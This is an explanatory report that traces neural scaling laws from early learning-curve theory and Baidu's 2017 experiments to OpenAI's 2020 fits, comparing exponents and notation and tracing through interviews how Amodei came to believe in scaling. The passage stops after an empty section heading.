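# From early learning-curve studies to OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models

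## What the 2020 scaling laws say and the terms needed to read them

A neural scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of data it learns from, or the computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws come from OpenAI and describe language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in each of those three quantities, provided the other two are not limiting performance. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. All the main experiments used Transformers, the design used in most language models. At a fixed size, the depth and width of the network made little difference.

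Scaling laws are useful in practice for forecasting. If error follows a simple curve, a laboratory can train several small, cheap models and use the results to estimate how well a large one will perform before paying to train it.

### Loss and tokens

The error in question is the cross-entropy loss, written $L$. A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The penalty for each prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69, and one hundredth costs 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over $T$ tokens of text outside the training set:

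$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Older work often reports perplexity, which is $e^L$ and easier to picture. Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) gives the standard example of a model that spreads its probability equally over 100 words and so has perplexity 100. Its loss is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats (6.6 bits in Goodman's base-2 logarithms).

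Goodman also notes that the true model of any source of text has the lowest perplexity possible for that source. Even the true model can't predict text perfectly, so its loss is above zero, and this minimum loss is the irreducible error. The three main equations of 2020 contain no term for it. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

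Losses are comparable only between models that split text the same way. OpenAI's scheme uses about 1.4 tokens per word and has 50,257 possible tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. In an earlier study at the Chinese search company Baidu, the word models chose among about 10,000 words and the character models among 98 symbols, so random guessing gives 9.2 nats per word and 4.6 nats per character. Comparisons between the two laboratories therefore have to rely mainly on how steeply the loss falls, rather than on its absolute level.

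### Parameters, data and compute

Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Model size, $N$, is the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out those in the embedding tables, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, because this gave a cleaner trend. Dataset size, $D$, is the number of tokens in the training text. OpenAI's dataset, WebText2, held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

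Training compute, $C$, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training proceeds in steps, each of which processes a batch of text and then adjusts the parameters once. With $B$ tokens per batch and $S$ steps, the 2020 paper uses the estimate

$$C \approx 6NBS$$

or six operations per parameter for every token processed. The unit is the PF-day: $10^{15}$ operations per second for a whole day, which makes $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from May 2018 also known as *AI and Compute*, had already used this unit to compare well-known systems. It put AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, at just under 0.006 PF-days. The standard run in the 2020 paper had 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens. For a model with a billion parameters that comes to about 9 PF-days, some 1,600 times AlexNet.

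The same run shows why $D$ and $BS$ need separate symbols. It processes 131 billion tokens ($BS$) from a dataset of 23 billion ($D$), so it goes through the text about six times, and $C$ includes the compute for every pass. $D$ and $BS$ are equal only when training goes through the dataset once, called one epoch.

### The three equations

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Going from one million parameters to two million has the same proportional effect as going from one billion to two billion. On a plot with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, and the exponent is its slope. The three fits are:

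$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D} \qquad L(C_{\min}) = \left(\frac{C_c^{\min}}{C_{\min}}\right)^{\alpha_C^{\min}}$$

$L(N)$ applies to models trained on ample data nearly to convergence, the point where the loss stops falling. $L(D)$ applies to a large model trained on a limited dataset until the test loss stops improving. $L(C_{\min})$ applies when data is ample and the model size is the best one for the amount of compute.

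$C_{\min}$ is compute adjusted for batch size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, had shown that increasing the batch size beyond a point called the critical batch size saves little time and wastes computation. Most of the 2020 runs used one fixed batch size, so the raw compute figures needed a correction. The exponent is 0.050 with the correction and 0.057 without it, because the two values are based on different measures of compute.

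| Fit | Exponent | Scale constant | Effect of doubling the input | Increase that would halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L(N)$ | 0.076 | $8.8 \times 10^{13}$ parameters | loss × 0.95 | about 9,000-fold |
| $L(D)$ | 0.095 | $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ tokens | loss × 0.94 | about 1,500-fold |
| $L(C_{\min})$ | 0.050 | $3.1 \times 10^{8}$ PF-days | loss × 0.97 | about a million-fold |

Take the first row. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, which is 0.95. For a model with 500 million parameters the formula gives 2.50 nats, and for one with a billion it gives 2.38. In terms of perplexity, the model goes from the equivalent of 12.2 equally likely tokens to 10.8. That is a modest gain for twice the parameters, and the last column shows how the cost mounts. (The column is plain arithmetic on the fits. The irreducible error would spoil it at some point.)

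The scale constants matter much less than the exponents. $N_c$ is the size at which the formula would give a loss of 1 nat, and Kaplan and colleagues note that its value depends on the vocabulary and has no fundamental meaning. Switching from nats to bits multiplies every loss by the same number, which shifts the line without changing its slope.

The word "law" overstates how well these patterns are understood. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) uses "scaling laws" for power-law decreases of error with more data, larger networks or more compute, and says that theory largely fails to explain them. For models with a finite number of dimensions, theory typically gives data exponents of 1/2 or 1. With an exponent of 1/2, four times the data would halve the error, compared with the 1,500-fold increase in the table. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that they had no solid theoretical understanding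 of any of their fits. They tried other functions, such as a logarithm, and found the power law clearly better, though they compared them only qualitatively. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review that covers both the Baidu and the OpenAI work, criticises the lack of statistical tests and rival formulas, and considers the power law only a good candidate. That seems fair. The exponents summarise the measurements well, but how far they extend has to be tested.

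### Learning curves and training curves

*Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) defines a learning curve as the error on new examples against the number of training examples. Each point comes from a finished training run. A training curve follows a single run from step to step, but the two plots look alike and often share a name. OpenAI's $L(D)$ is a learning curve by the 1992 definition. The researchers trained a 36-layer model on subsets of WebText2 of different sizes, ended each run when its test loss stopped falling, and plotted the final losses.

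The 2017 Baidu study by Hestness, Narang and colleagues, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, draws this distinction in its first footnote, and its power laws describe learning curves. OpenAI fitted both kinds. Kaplan and colleagues also used "learning curve" for loss against training steps, which has confused readers since. Their rule for dividing a compute budget depends on their equation for this training curve.

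Similar exponents can come from different kinds of learning curves. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, trained Transformers without repeating any text and found that test loss fell as a power of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.067, almost exactly Baidu's figure for word models. In one-epoch training, the number of steps is proportional to the amount of data, so the two horizontal axes differ only by a constant factor. But Baidu trained a separate, larger model for each larger dataset, while Komatsuzaki measured a single model at different points in its training run. The match between the exponents may be meaningful or a coincidence.

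A learning curve follows a power law only in its middle region. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) describes three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. In the power-law region that follows, each further example helps by a predictable amount. At the far end, the curve flattens towards the irreducible error. A fitted exponent describes the middle region, and including points from either end makes the fit too shallow.

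### One notation for several papers

From here on, this report uses OpenAI's letters, $L$, $N$, $D$ and $C$, and writes exponents for falling loss as positive numbers. Baidu's papers write the data curve as $\varepsilon(m) = \alpha m^{\beta_g}$, where $m$ is the amount of data and the exponent is negative. Multiplying out the constant in OpenAI's $L(D)$ gives the same form, roughly $20 \times D^{-0.095}$, so in Baidu's letters $\alpha \approx 20$ and $\beta_g = -0.095$. Baidu uses $\alpha$ for the multiplier, while OpenAI uses it for the exponent. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) uses $m$ for parameters instead of data.

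| Quantity | OpenAI, and here | Baidu | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or error | $L$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| Training data | $D$ | $m$ | $n$ |
| Parameters | $N$ | $s(m)$ in 2017, $p(m)$ in 2019 | $m$ |
| Exponent of the data curve | $\alpha_D$, positive | $\beta_g$, negative | $\alpha$, positive |
| Multiplier of the data curve | $D_c^{\alpha_D}$ | $\alpha$ | $a$ |

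For a model of fixed size, Baidu's 2017 study adds a constant, $\gamma$, to the data curve. This constant is the error left when the model has run out of capacity. A larger model can lower $\gamma$, but not the irreducible error. The study's exponent $\beta_p$ describes how the best model size grows with the dataset, $N \propto D^{\beta_p}$. OpenAI instead gives $D$ as a power of $N$, so readers have to invert one of the relations before comparing them.

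### The question of inheritance

Much of this was in print before January 2020. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs used straight lines on logarithmic axes to predict how a classifier would do on a larger training set. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) measured error against data for up to a billion words of text. Baidu's study, from a laboratory where some of the OpenAI authors had worked, came out two years before OpenAI's. OpenAI extended its fits to images and video later in 2020, and in 2022 the Chinchilla study from Google's laboratory DeepMind overturned the 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget. Which parts of the 2020 result came from earlier work, and whose work was it?

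| Date | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Amari and colleagues | Derive four power-law types of learning curve |
| 1993 | Cortes and colleagues | Extrapolate learning curves to choose between classifiers |
| July 2001 | Banko and Brill | Test language methods on up to a billion words |
| August 2001 | Goodman | Compares language-modelling techniques at several data sizes |
| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues | Measure power-law learning curves in four domains at Baidu |
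| May 2018 | OpenAI | Estimates the training compute of well-known systems in PF-days |
| December 2018 | McCandlish and colleagues | Predict the largest useful batch size |
| 2019 | Hestness and colleagues | Project the data, model size and compute that accuracy targets would require |
| June 2019 | Komatsuzaki | Trades model size against training steps in one-epoch training |
| September 2019 | Rosenfeld and colleagues | Fit error to model size and data in one formula |
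| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues | Fit loss to size, data and compute, and derive a rule for dividing a budget |
| October 2020 | OpenAI's follow-up study | Extends the fits to images, video and other data |
| February 2021 | Hutter | Builds a toy model that yields any power-law exponent |
| March 2021 | *The Shape of Learning Curves* | Reviews the evidence for power-law learning curves |
| March 2022 | DeepMind's Chinchilla study | Finds that model size and data should grow in equal proportion |

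## How loss falls with more training data, from early learning curves to Baidu

The relationship between loss and the amount of training data is the oldest part of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws. By 1992 theorists had derived power laws for how error falls with the number of training examples, and a year later engineers were using them to plan training runs. The theorists derived exponents between 0.5 and 2, but the exponent later measured for language models was below 0.1.

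### Why theory expected steep curves

A coin shows where an exponent of 0.5 can come from. Suppose a model has to estimate the probability of heads for a fair coin, and all it does is count the heads in $D$ tosses. The average gap between its estimate and the truth is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi D}}$$

which is 4 percentage points after 100 tosses and 0.4 after 10,000. A hundred times the data removes nine tenths of the error. Hestness and colleagues work through this case in an appendix to their 2017 study. The exponent also depends on how one scores the error. The average squared gap is $1/(4D)$, so squared error has an exponent of 1. Cross-entropy behaves like the squared gap when the estimate is close to the truth, so on this simple picture ten times the data should remove nine tenths of the avoidable loss.

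Theorists in the early 1990s derived similar results for neural networks. Amari and colleagues described four types of learning curve, with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the assumptions made about the problem. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning from Examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby applied methods from physics to networks with many weights. Cortes and colleagues, who built on that work, report that its exponents range from 0.5 to 1 for tasks the network can't learn perfectly.

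Other theorists looked for upper bounds on the error for a given number of training examples, rather than its average. These bounds also follow power laws, but only under strong assumptions, such as that at least one of the available models fits the data correctly. Hestness and colleagues judged the bounds too loose to predict the error of real systems. They also objected that the averages are taken over all possible data distributions, and so may not describe learning on one particular distribution, such as English text.

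### Forecasting from small training sets at Bell Labs

Cortes and colleagues couldn't train every candidate network on their full database of 60,000 handwritten digit images, because each would take three weeks. The best candidate on a small sample may not be the best on the full database, since learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples is no longer the best beyond 15,000.

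So they extrapolated each curve. They assumed that test error falls towards a floor, $a$, as the training set grows, while training error rises towards the same floor because a large set is harder to fit than a small one:

$$E_{\text{test}} = a + \frac{b}{D^{\alpha}} \qquad E_{\text{train}} = a - \frac{b}{D^{\alpha}}$$

Adding the two errors gives $2a$, and subtracting them gives $2b/D^{\alpha}$. On logarithmic axes, the sum is a flat line and the difference is a sloping one. The method is to measure both errors at a few moderate training-set sizes, draw the two lines, read off $a$, $b$ and $\alpha$, and extend the curve to the full database. The training error is useful because the sum gives the floor, $a$, directly, which is hard to estimate from test errors that are still falling.

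The method worked well on a simple classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Cortes and colleagues used measurements on up to 2,560 examples to predict the errors at up to 15,360. They then tried a harder case, a modified version of LeNet, a well-known digit-recognition network. From three measurements on small training sets, they predicted that the modified network would have less than half the original's error when trained on all 60,000 images. They then trained it for three weeks, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

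OpenAI later used scaling laws in much the same way, on a far larger scale. But this formula includes a floor, which the 2020 equations do not.

The Bell Labs exponents were between 0.5 and 1, as theory predicted, but they also varied in a way that no theory explained. Across three tasks, the exponent fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 as the tasks got harder (judged by their floors). The researchers thought the limited number of inputs, 256, might be responsible. Three tasks on small classifiers are thin evidence that language, with its small exponent, is an extreme case of the same pattern.

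### Text, images and speech before Baidu's study

Banko and Brill, at Microsoft Research, wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide whether to work on algorithms, add richer features or collect more text. Their test task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as *then* and *than*. Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so no one had to label examples by hand. They assembled a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and trained four simple learning methods on growing portions of it. They tested the methods on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and used no text from that newspaper for training.

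Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of corpus size, all the way to a billion words. For *then* and *than*, it went from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion. For *among* and *between*, it went from 81.8% to 90.2%. If the errors followed a power law between those two points, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09, already well below anything in the theory. (Two points can't establish a power law, of course.)

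Letting three of the methods vote improved accuracy on small corpora, but it helped little beyond a million words and lowered accuracy on the largest corpus. The labels also had to be accurate. When Banko and Brill let their classifiers label new text automatically, accuracy on *then* and *than* rose to 97.2% with 100 million words of it but fell to 95.9% with 500 million, slightly below where it had started.

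Banko and Brill described their curves as "log-linear". Hestness and colleagues later read the same curves as a power law in the error. They also cite a 2017 study of image classification by Sun, Shrivastava, Singh and Gupta, who concluded that accuracy grows logarithmically with data, and they call that conclusion curious. The two forms can be nearly identical over a hundredfold increase in data. If the error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.1, it falls from 1 to 0.79 after a tenfold increase and to 0.63 after a hundredfold increase. A logarithmic curve with the same endpoints gives 0.82 after a tenfold increase, and few experiments of the time could have distinguished the two. With much more data, the predictions differ greatly. The logarithmic curve reaches zero error after about a 260,000-fold increase, when the power law still has 29% of the error left.

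Goodman measured language models proper, which makes his work closer in subject to OpenAI's. He studied n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences, on 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 284 million words of business news. His question was which techniques work best, and he compared them at each size instead of fitting a curve through the sizes. The results still bear on the shape of such curves, because the techniques didn't gain equally from data:

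- Grouping similar words together was worth about 0.2 bits per word on small corpora and only 0.1 on the largest.
- Using separate models for different types of sentence was worth about 0.1 bits on the smallest corpus and nearly 0.3 on the largest.
- With 100,000 words, looking back further than two words gained nothing. With 284 million, small gains continued up to six words back.

So a model that can use more context does better only when there is enough text to fill in its counts. Goodman also cites earlier work comparing two standard methods for handling rare sequences, in which one did better with a small training set and the other with a large one. The same kind of reversal had worried the Bell Labs group. He was pessimistic about the practical value of language-modelling research, and thought that just training on more text could probably reduce speech-recognition errors as much as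 the elaborate techniques did.

The clearest numbers before 2017 come from speech recognition. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes Baidu's speech recogniser of the same name, a neural network that turns audio directly into text. The Baidu team trained a network with 68 million parameters on random samples of its English recordings, from 1% to 100%, and stopped training early based on the error on held-out speech. The table gives the word error rate, in per cent, on two development sets. Each exponent is calculated from its own row and the row above.

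| Hours of training speech | Error, regular speech | Error, noisy speech | Exponent, regular | Exponent, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 | | |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The Baidu team called this a power law and said the error fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. That figure is right for the second tenfold increase, but the first cut the error by more than half. On regular speech, the curve becomes shallower at every step, which wouldn't happen under a pure power law.

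The most likely reason is that the network stayed the same size while the data grew a hundredfold. In a separate test on the full dataset, going from 70 million to 100 million parameters in a similar network lowered the regular error from 8.44% to 7.73%. A larger network could therefore still learn more from the same data, and the fixed size was at least part of the limit. The team also suspected that hours of audio were the wrong measure, because new speakers, rooms and microphones might matter as much as more audio. They didn't have the labels to check.

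### Baidu's procedure

By 2017, different groups using different methods had found power laws for several tasks. Some of the curves bent because the model was too small. Hestness and colleagues set out to measure learning curves in four fields with one method that avoided this problem. The work took about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs took six weeks.

For each field they chose a large dataset and a network design that had recently given the best results on it. They shuffled the data so that any part of it would resemble the whole, then cut subsets ("shards") from it. Each shard was roughly twice the size of the last, starting with 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the data and spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every model in a field on the same validation set, which did not overlap with any shard.

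Then they searched for the best model for each shard. On the smallest shard, they tried many combinations of depth and width and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. For the next shard, they estimated how much larger the model should be, trained a range of models around that size, and again kept the best. They usually searched over batch size and learning rate too, and sometimes repeated runs with different random seeds. They removed weight decay and similar techniques, which keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, because these would have obscured the effect of model size. The final curve plots the best model's loss for each shard, and its slope on logarithmic axes is the exponent.

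Baidu's translation experiment shows how much the choice of model matters. The researchers trained German-to-English networks of 17 million and 48 million parameters on every shard of the training data and measured the share of tokens that each got wrong. A power law plus a constant fitted each network's error to within 0.6%, with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300. When they instead took the best network for each shard, the exponent was about 0.128.

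Both kinds of number are legitimate, but they measure different things. With a constant in the formula, $L = \gamma + aD^{-\alpha}$, the exponent describes only how quickly the model approaches its own limit, $\gamma$. The slope of the whole curve on logarithmic axes is

$$\alpha \times \frac{L - \gamma}{L}$$

so when half the remaining error is the constant, the slope is half of $\alpha$. The Bell Labs exponents of 0.6 to 0.9 also come from a formula with a constant. It would be a mistake to set them beside 0.128 and conclude that translation is five or more times harder to learn.

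The speech results support the capacity explanation for the bend in the 2015 table. Using the same 11,940 hours of recordings, Hestness and colleagues found that a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours and one with 6 million at around 860. At a similar ratio of hours to parameters, a network with 68 million parameters would stop improving at roughly 7,000 to 10,000 hours, which is within the table's range. This is only a rough check, since the networks and the error measure had changed.

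### Baidu's exponents for language and other fields

The language experiments used the Billion Word corpus, a public collection of almost a billion words. For the word models, Hestness and colleagues trained LSTMs with two or four layers and recurrent highway networks. Both are recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The training sets ranged from 0.1% to 40% of the corpus, or from just under a million words to somewhat under 400 million. Hestness and colleagues reported that loss fell as a power law with an exponent within 1% of 0.0656 in all cases, but an appendix lists 0.070 for the highway networks, so the agreement is a little looser. The kind of network affected the height of the curve much more than its slope.

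The character models were deeper highway networks, trained on shards containing 0.01% to 4% of the same corpus. Their exponent was 0.0936 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.0954 with Adam, another training algorithm. Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5% but hardly changed its slope.

These exponents are so small that halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much data for the word models and about 1,600 times as much for the character models. With classical theory's exponent of 0.5, it would take four times as much. Hestness and colleagues had no explanation for the gap, and they pointed out that anyone who found a way to steepen the curve for language would gain enormously. They suggested changing the data, for instance by filtering it, since none of the changes they had tried making to the models had steepened the curve.

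The other fields learned faster:

| Field | Networks | Measure of error | Exponent | Error after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | × 0.74 |
| Image classification | ResNets | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | × 0.49 |
| Image classification | ResNets | Cross-entropy | 0.350 | × 0.45 |
| Image classification | ResNets | Right answer not in top five guesses | 0.488 | × 0.33 |
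| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 and an attention model | Wrong characters | 0.299 and 0.296 | × 0.50 and × 0.51 |

The three image rows describe the same type of network on the same photographs, but the exponent ranges from 0.31 to 0.49 because it depends on the measure of error as much as on the task. Ranking the fields by how fast their error falls with more data is therefore risky. Language still stands out, because even with cross-entropy as the measure of error, the exponent for images is about five times that for the word models.

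The straight lines depended partly on tuning. On the larger shards, the language models' loss began to drift above the trend, starting at 10% of the corpus for word models and 2% for character models. Hestness and colleagues took the drift as a sign of poor settings and closed much of the gap by putting more work into batch sizes and learning rates for those shards, which brought the word models onto the line or just above it. They also recommend looking for such drift as a way to find faults in training.

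That is sensible engineering, but it weakens the evidence at the top end. If researchers keep tuning the points that miss the line and leave the others alone, the line will appear to fit better than it should. In defence of the practice, tuning can only reveal what a model is able to reach, and the improved losses were real. I would trust the middle of the curves more than the last few points, because several kinds of network agreed there without special treatment.

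### OpenAI's data curve

Kaplan and colleagues used a simpler design, training the same 36-layer Transformer on every subset of WebText2 instead of searching for the best model for each amount of data. The model had a width of 1,280 and, by their formula, about 700 million parameters outside the embedding tables.

A model of that size can memorise a small subset. Its test loss at first falls as it would with unlimited data, then levels off and starts to rise. Stopping training at the lowest point gives the model's best result from that subset, so early stopping partly replaces Baidu's search over model sizes. The idea is that with a large enough model, only the amount of data limits the loss.

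The fitted exponent was 0.095. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted model size and data together, it was 0.103, so the choice of fit alone changes it by about 8%. The smallest subset in the joint fit, about 20 million tokens, didn't follow the equation well. One pass through it took only 40 training steps, and the researchers suggested that training might behave differently with so little text. They also kept dropout, a technique that limits memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network, at 10% throughout. Tuning it more carefully would probably have lowered the loss most on the small subsets, making the curve shallower.

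At the other end, the joint fit implies that beyond about 4 billion tokens, a model with 700 million parameters is limited more by its size than by its data. That may be why the paper claims only "over two orders of magnitude" for the data trend, although the full dataset is about a thousand times the size of the smallest subset. Baidu's largest language shard was 400 times the size of its smallest. OpenAI's advance in studying the effect of data was therefore to use more text and a newer kind of network, over much the same relative range.

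| | Baidu, words | Baidu, characters | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Billion Word corpus | Billion Word corpus | WebText2 |
| Network | LSTMs and recurrent highway networks | Recurrent highway networks | Transformer |
| Model size | Best found for each shard | Best found for each shard | One size, about 700 million |
| Exponent | 0.066 | 0.094 | 0.095 |
| Loss after ten times the data | × 0.86 | × 0.81 | × 0.80 |

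The last row is 10 raised to the power of minus the exponent. OpenAI's formula gives a loss of 3.50 nats at 100 million tokens and 2.82 at a billion. With Baidu's word exponent, the loss would fall from 3.50 to only 3.01 over the same range. The gap widens with every further tenfold increase in data.

OpenAI's exponent of 0.095 is almost the same as Baidu's 0.094 for characters, but the match is hard to interpret because OpenAI's tokens average 4.3 characters, which makes them much closer to words than to characters. If the size of the unit determined the exponent, OpenAI's figure should be nearer 0.066.

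Baidu's word and character models learned from the same corpus but had clearly different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that changing the vocabulary multiplies the loss by a constant, which would leave the exponent unchanged. A good argument supports this assumption. Two equally good models of the same text assign it the same total probability, however they divide it up, so their average losses differ only because the number of units differs.

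That needn't refute the assumption, because the two sets of models differed in other ways. The word models had a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words, with one "unknown" symbol for all others, so they never had to predict rare words. The character models had to spell those words out, processed at most 150 characters at a time, and trained on shards a tenth the size. Baidu and OpenAI also used different text sources, networks and ways of choosing a model. Neither study varied the vocabulary alone, so their results don't isolate its effect.

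## How people and convictions moved from Baidu to OpenAI

Dario Amodei and Rewon Child, who wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper with eight others, had earlier worked on speech recognition at Baidu. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, has said in several interviews that he first noticed the benefits of scale there, so his belief in scaling goes back in part to Baidu. But he left well before Baidu published its power laws in December 2017, and no published document shows him taking a Baidu equation or exponent to OpenAI.

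Author lists and contribution notes date from the time of the work. The personal accounts come from interviews given between 2023 and 2026, when everyone knew scaling had worked and several of the speakers ran companies built on it.

### Amodei at Baidu

Amodei came to AI from biology. According to Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he studied the retina for his doctorate at Princeton and later researched proteins in and around tumours at Stanford, which convinced him that biology was too complex for human researchers alone. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, was building a team with a $100 million budget from Baidu. He approached Amodei, who applied. The team didn't know what to do with an applicant from biology, but Greg Diamos, an early member and later an author of the 2017 study, read some of Amodei's Stanford code and argued for hiring him. Amodei started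 in November 2014.

His task was to build the best speech recogniser he could. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this had been lucky, because Baidu had plenty of data and processors and, unlike a university, didn't need him to come up with a clever new idea. So he tried the simplest experiments. He added layers to the recurrent network, trained it for longer, checked how long it took to overfit, and added new data while repeating the data fewer times. He saw "very consistent patterns" and, as a newcomer, didn't realise that this was an unusual way to look at the problem.

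In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei says that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". He doesn't claim to have found a law, and he and his colleagues had only an informal sense that more data, larger models and longer training all helped.

The team as a whole did take measurements, and published them in its 2015 paper *Deep Speech 2*. Amodei is listed first because the names are in alphabetical order. He told Kantrowitz that the work's "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him. On this evidence, he left Baidu with a rough power law for one speech network and a general impression about everything else.

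Diamos recalls a more direct influence on OpenAI. In Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), a podcast interview, he traces the 2017 study to Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the speech project. Engel ran sweeps over all the system's settings, and in one of the resulting plots, accuracy seemed to follow a simple equation based on the amount of data and the size of the network. Diamos later took charge of about 40 researchers and had them try to reproduce the result. They spent about a year testing it on images, language models and other speech models, and found no exceptions. He says Amodei "really got it" and later put the idea into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

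Kantrowitz reports that Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 after ten months at Google, so he had left Baidu by February 2016 at the latest, more than a year and a half before the study appeared. He may well have seen Engel's plot, but he probably missed most of the year of follow-up work, and neither he nor Engel is among the study's nine authors. Diamos saw the Baidu work at first hand, but he is describing GPT-2 from outside. He also dates the study's publication to 2016, a year too early, so his memory of the order of events may be unreliable. When Amodei explains how he came to believe in scaling, he credits his own experiments and two colleagues at OpenAI, and doesn't mention the 2017 study.

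### Sutskever, the 2017 memo and GPT-1

Disputes over control broke up the Baidu team, according to Kantrowitz. Elon Musk invited Amodei to a dinner with OpenAI's future founders. Amodei was unsure about the new organisation and instead joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He moved to OpenAI in 2016 to work on AI safety.

At Baidu, Amodei had assumed that the pattern might be peculiar to speech. He told Patel that a remark by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, helped change his mind. When Amodei and Sutskever met, shortly before OpenAI started, one of the first things Sutskever said was "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that a model will improve if researchers give it good data and enough room, keep its calculations numerically stable, and otherwise don't interfere.

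That slogan is not much evidence about scaling, but it matters to the history because Sutskever had not worked at Baidu. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Sutskever may have been the first to hold this view, and that a few people reached it at around the same time. So by Amodei's own account, Baidu wasn't the only source of his conviction. At OpenAI he saw the same pattern in a system that played the video game Dota, and in robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample because its data are so scarce, but Amodei looked at how performance changed within the available data and found the usual trend.

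He set out his view in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. It remains unpublished, so outsiders know it only from later descriptions. In Patel's second interview, *Dario Amodei* (2026), he summarised its argument as being that clever new methods matter little and only a few things matter much. He thought he had listed seven, of which the first five were:

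1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal for a reward

The sixth and seventh concerned normalisation or conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network stable to prevent problems in training. This is close to what he had taken from Sutskever.

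The list is broader and much vaguer than the 2020 paper. Amodei wrote the memo with robotics and game-playing in mind as well as language, and his summary includes no equation. Compute, data and training time all reappear in the 2020 paper as measured quantities. Model size, which Kaplan and colleagues most wanted to increase, isn't on the list by name, although a larger model needs more compute. A reader who accepted the memo would expect a bigger budget to help, but wouldn't know whether to spend it on a larger model or more text.

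Language became the obvious place to test the idea because of GPT-1, a Transformer that the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained to predict the next word. Amodei already thought this task was unusually rich, because a model has to work out what a character knows to continue a story correctly, or what two plus two makes to finish a sum. He told Patel that he was convinced because a little further training then let the same model do quite different tasks, and he described a good language model as "halfway to everywhere".

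The date of the memo is slightly uncertain. Amodei says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, as Kantrowitz notes. Amodei also remembers Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may mean that he had seen the results inside the company. If the memo does date from 2017, he probably wrote it before Baidu's study appeared that December. A conversation that Anthropic recorded among its founders gives some support for the memo's existence, but not for its date. One founder remembers visiting Amodei's office before they worked together and says that Amodei "probably" explained the big blob of compute and how to count parameters.

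GPT-2 followed in 2019. By Amodei's account, GPT-1 had learned from a narrow body of literary text, about a billion words, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and generalised much better.

The 2020 scaling laws paper's links to GPT-2 are well documented, but no similar set of borrowings links it to Baidu. Kaplan and colleagues made their dataset, WebText2, by adding Reddit links from January to October 2018 to GPT-2's dataset. They split the text into tokens with GPT-2's method. To test whether a network's shape matters, they compared other shapes with GPT-2's, which has 48 layers, and found that a network with only 6 much wider layers came within 3% of its loss.

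### When Amodei became convinced

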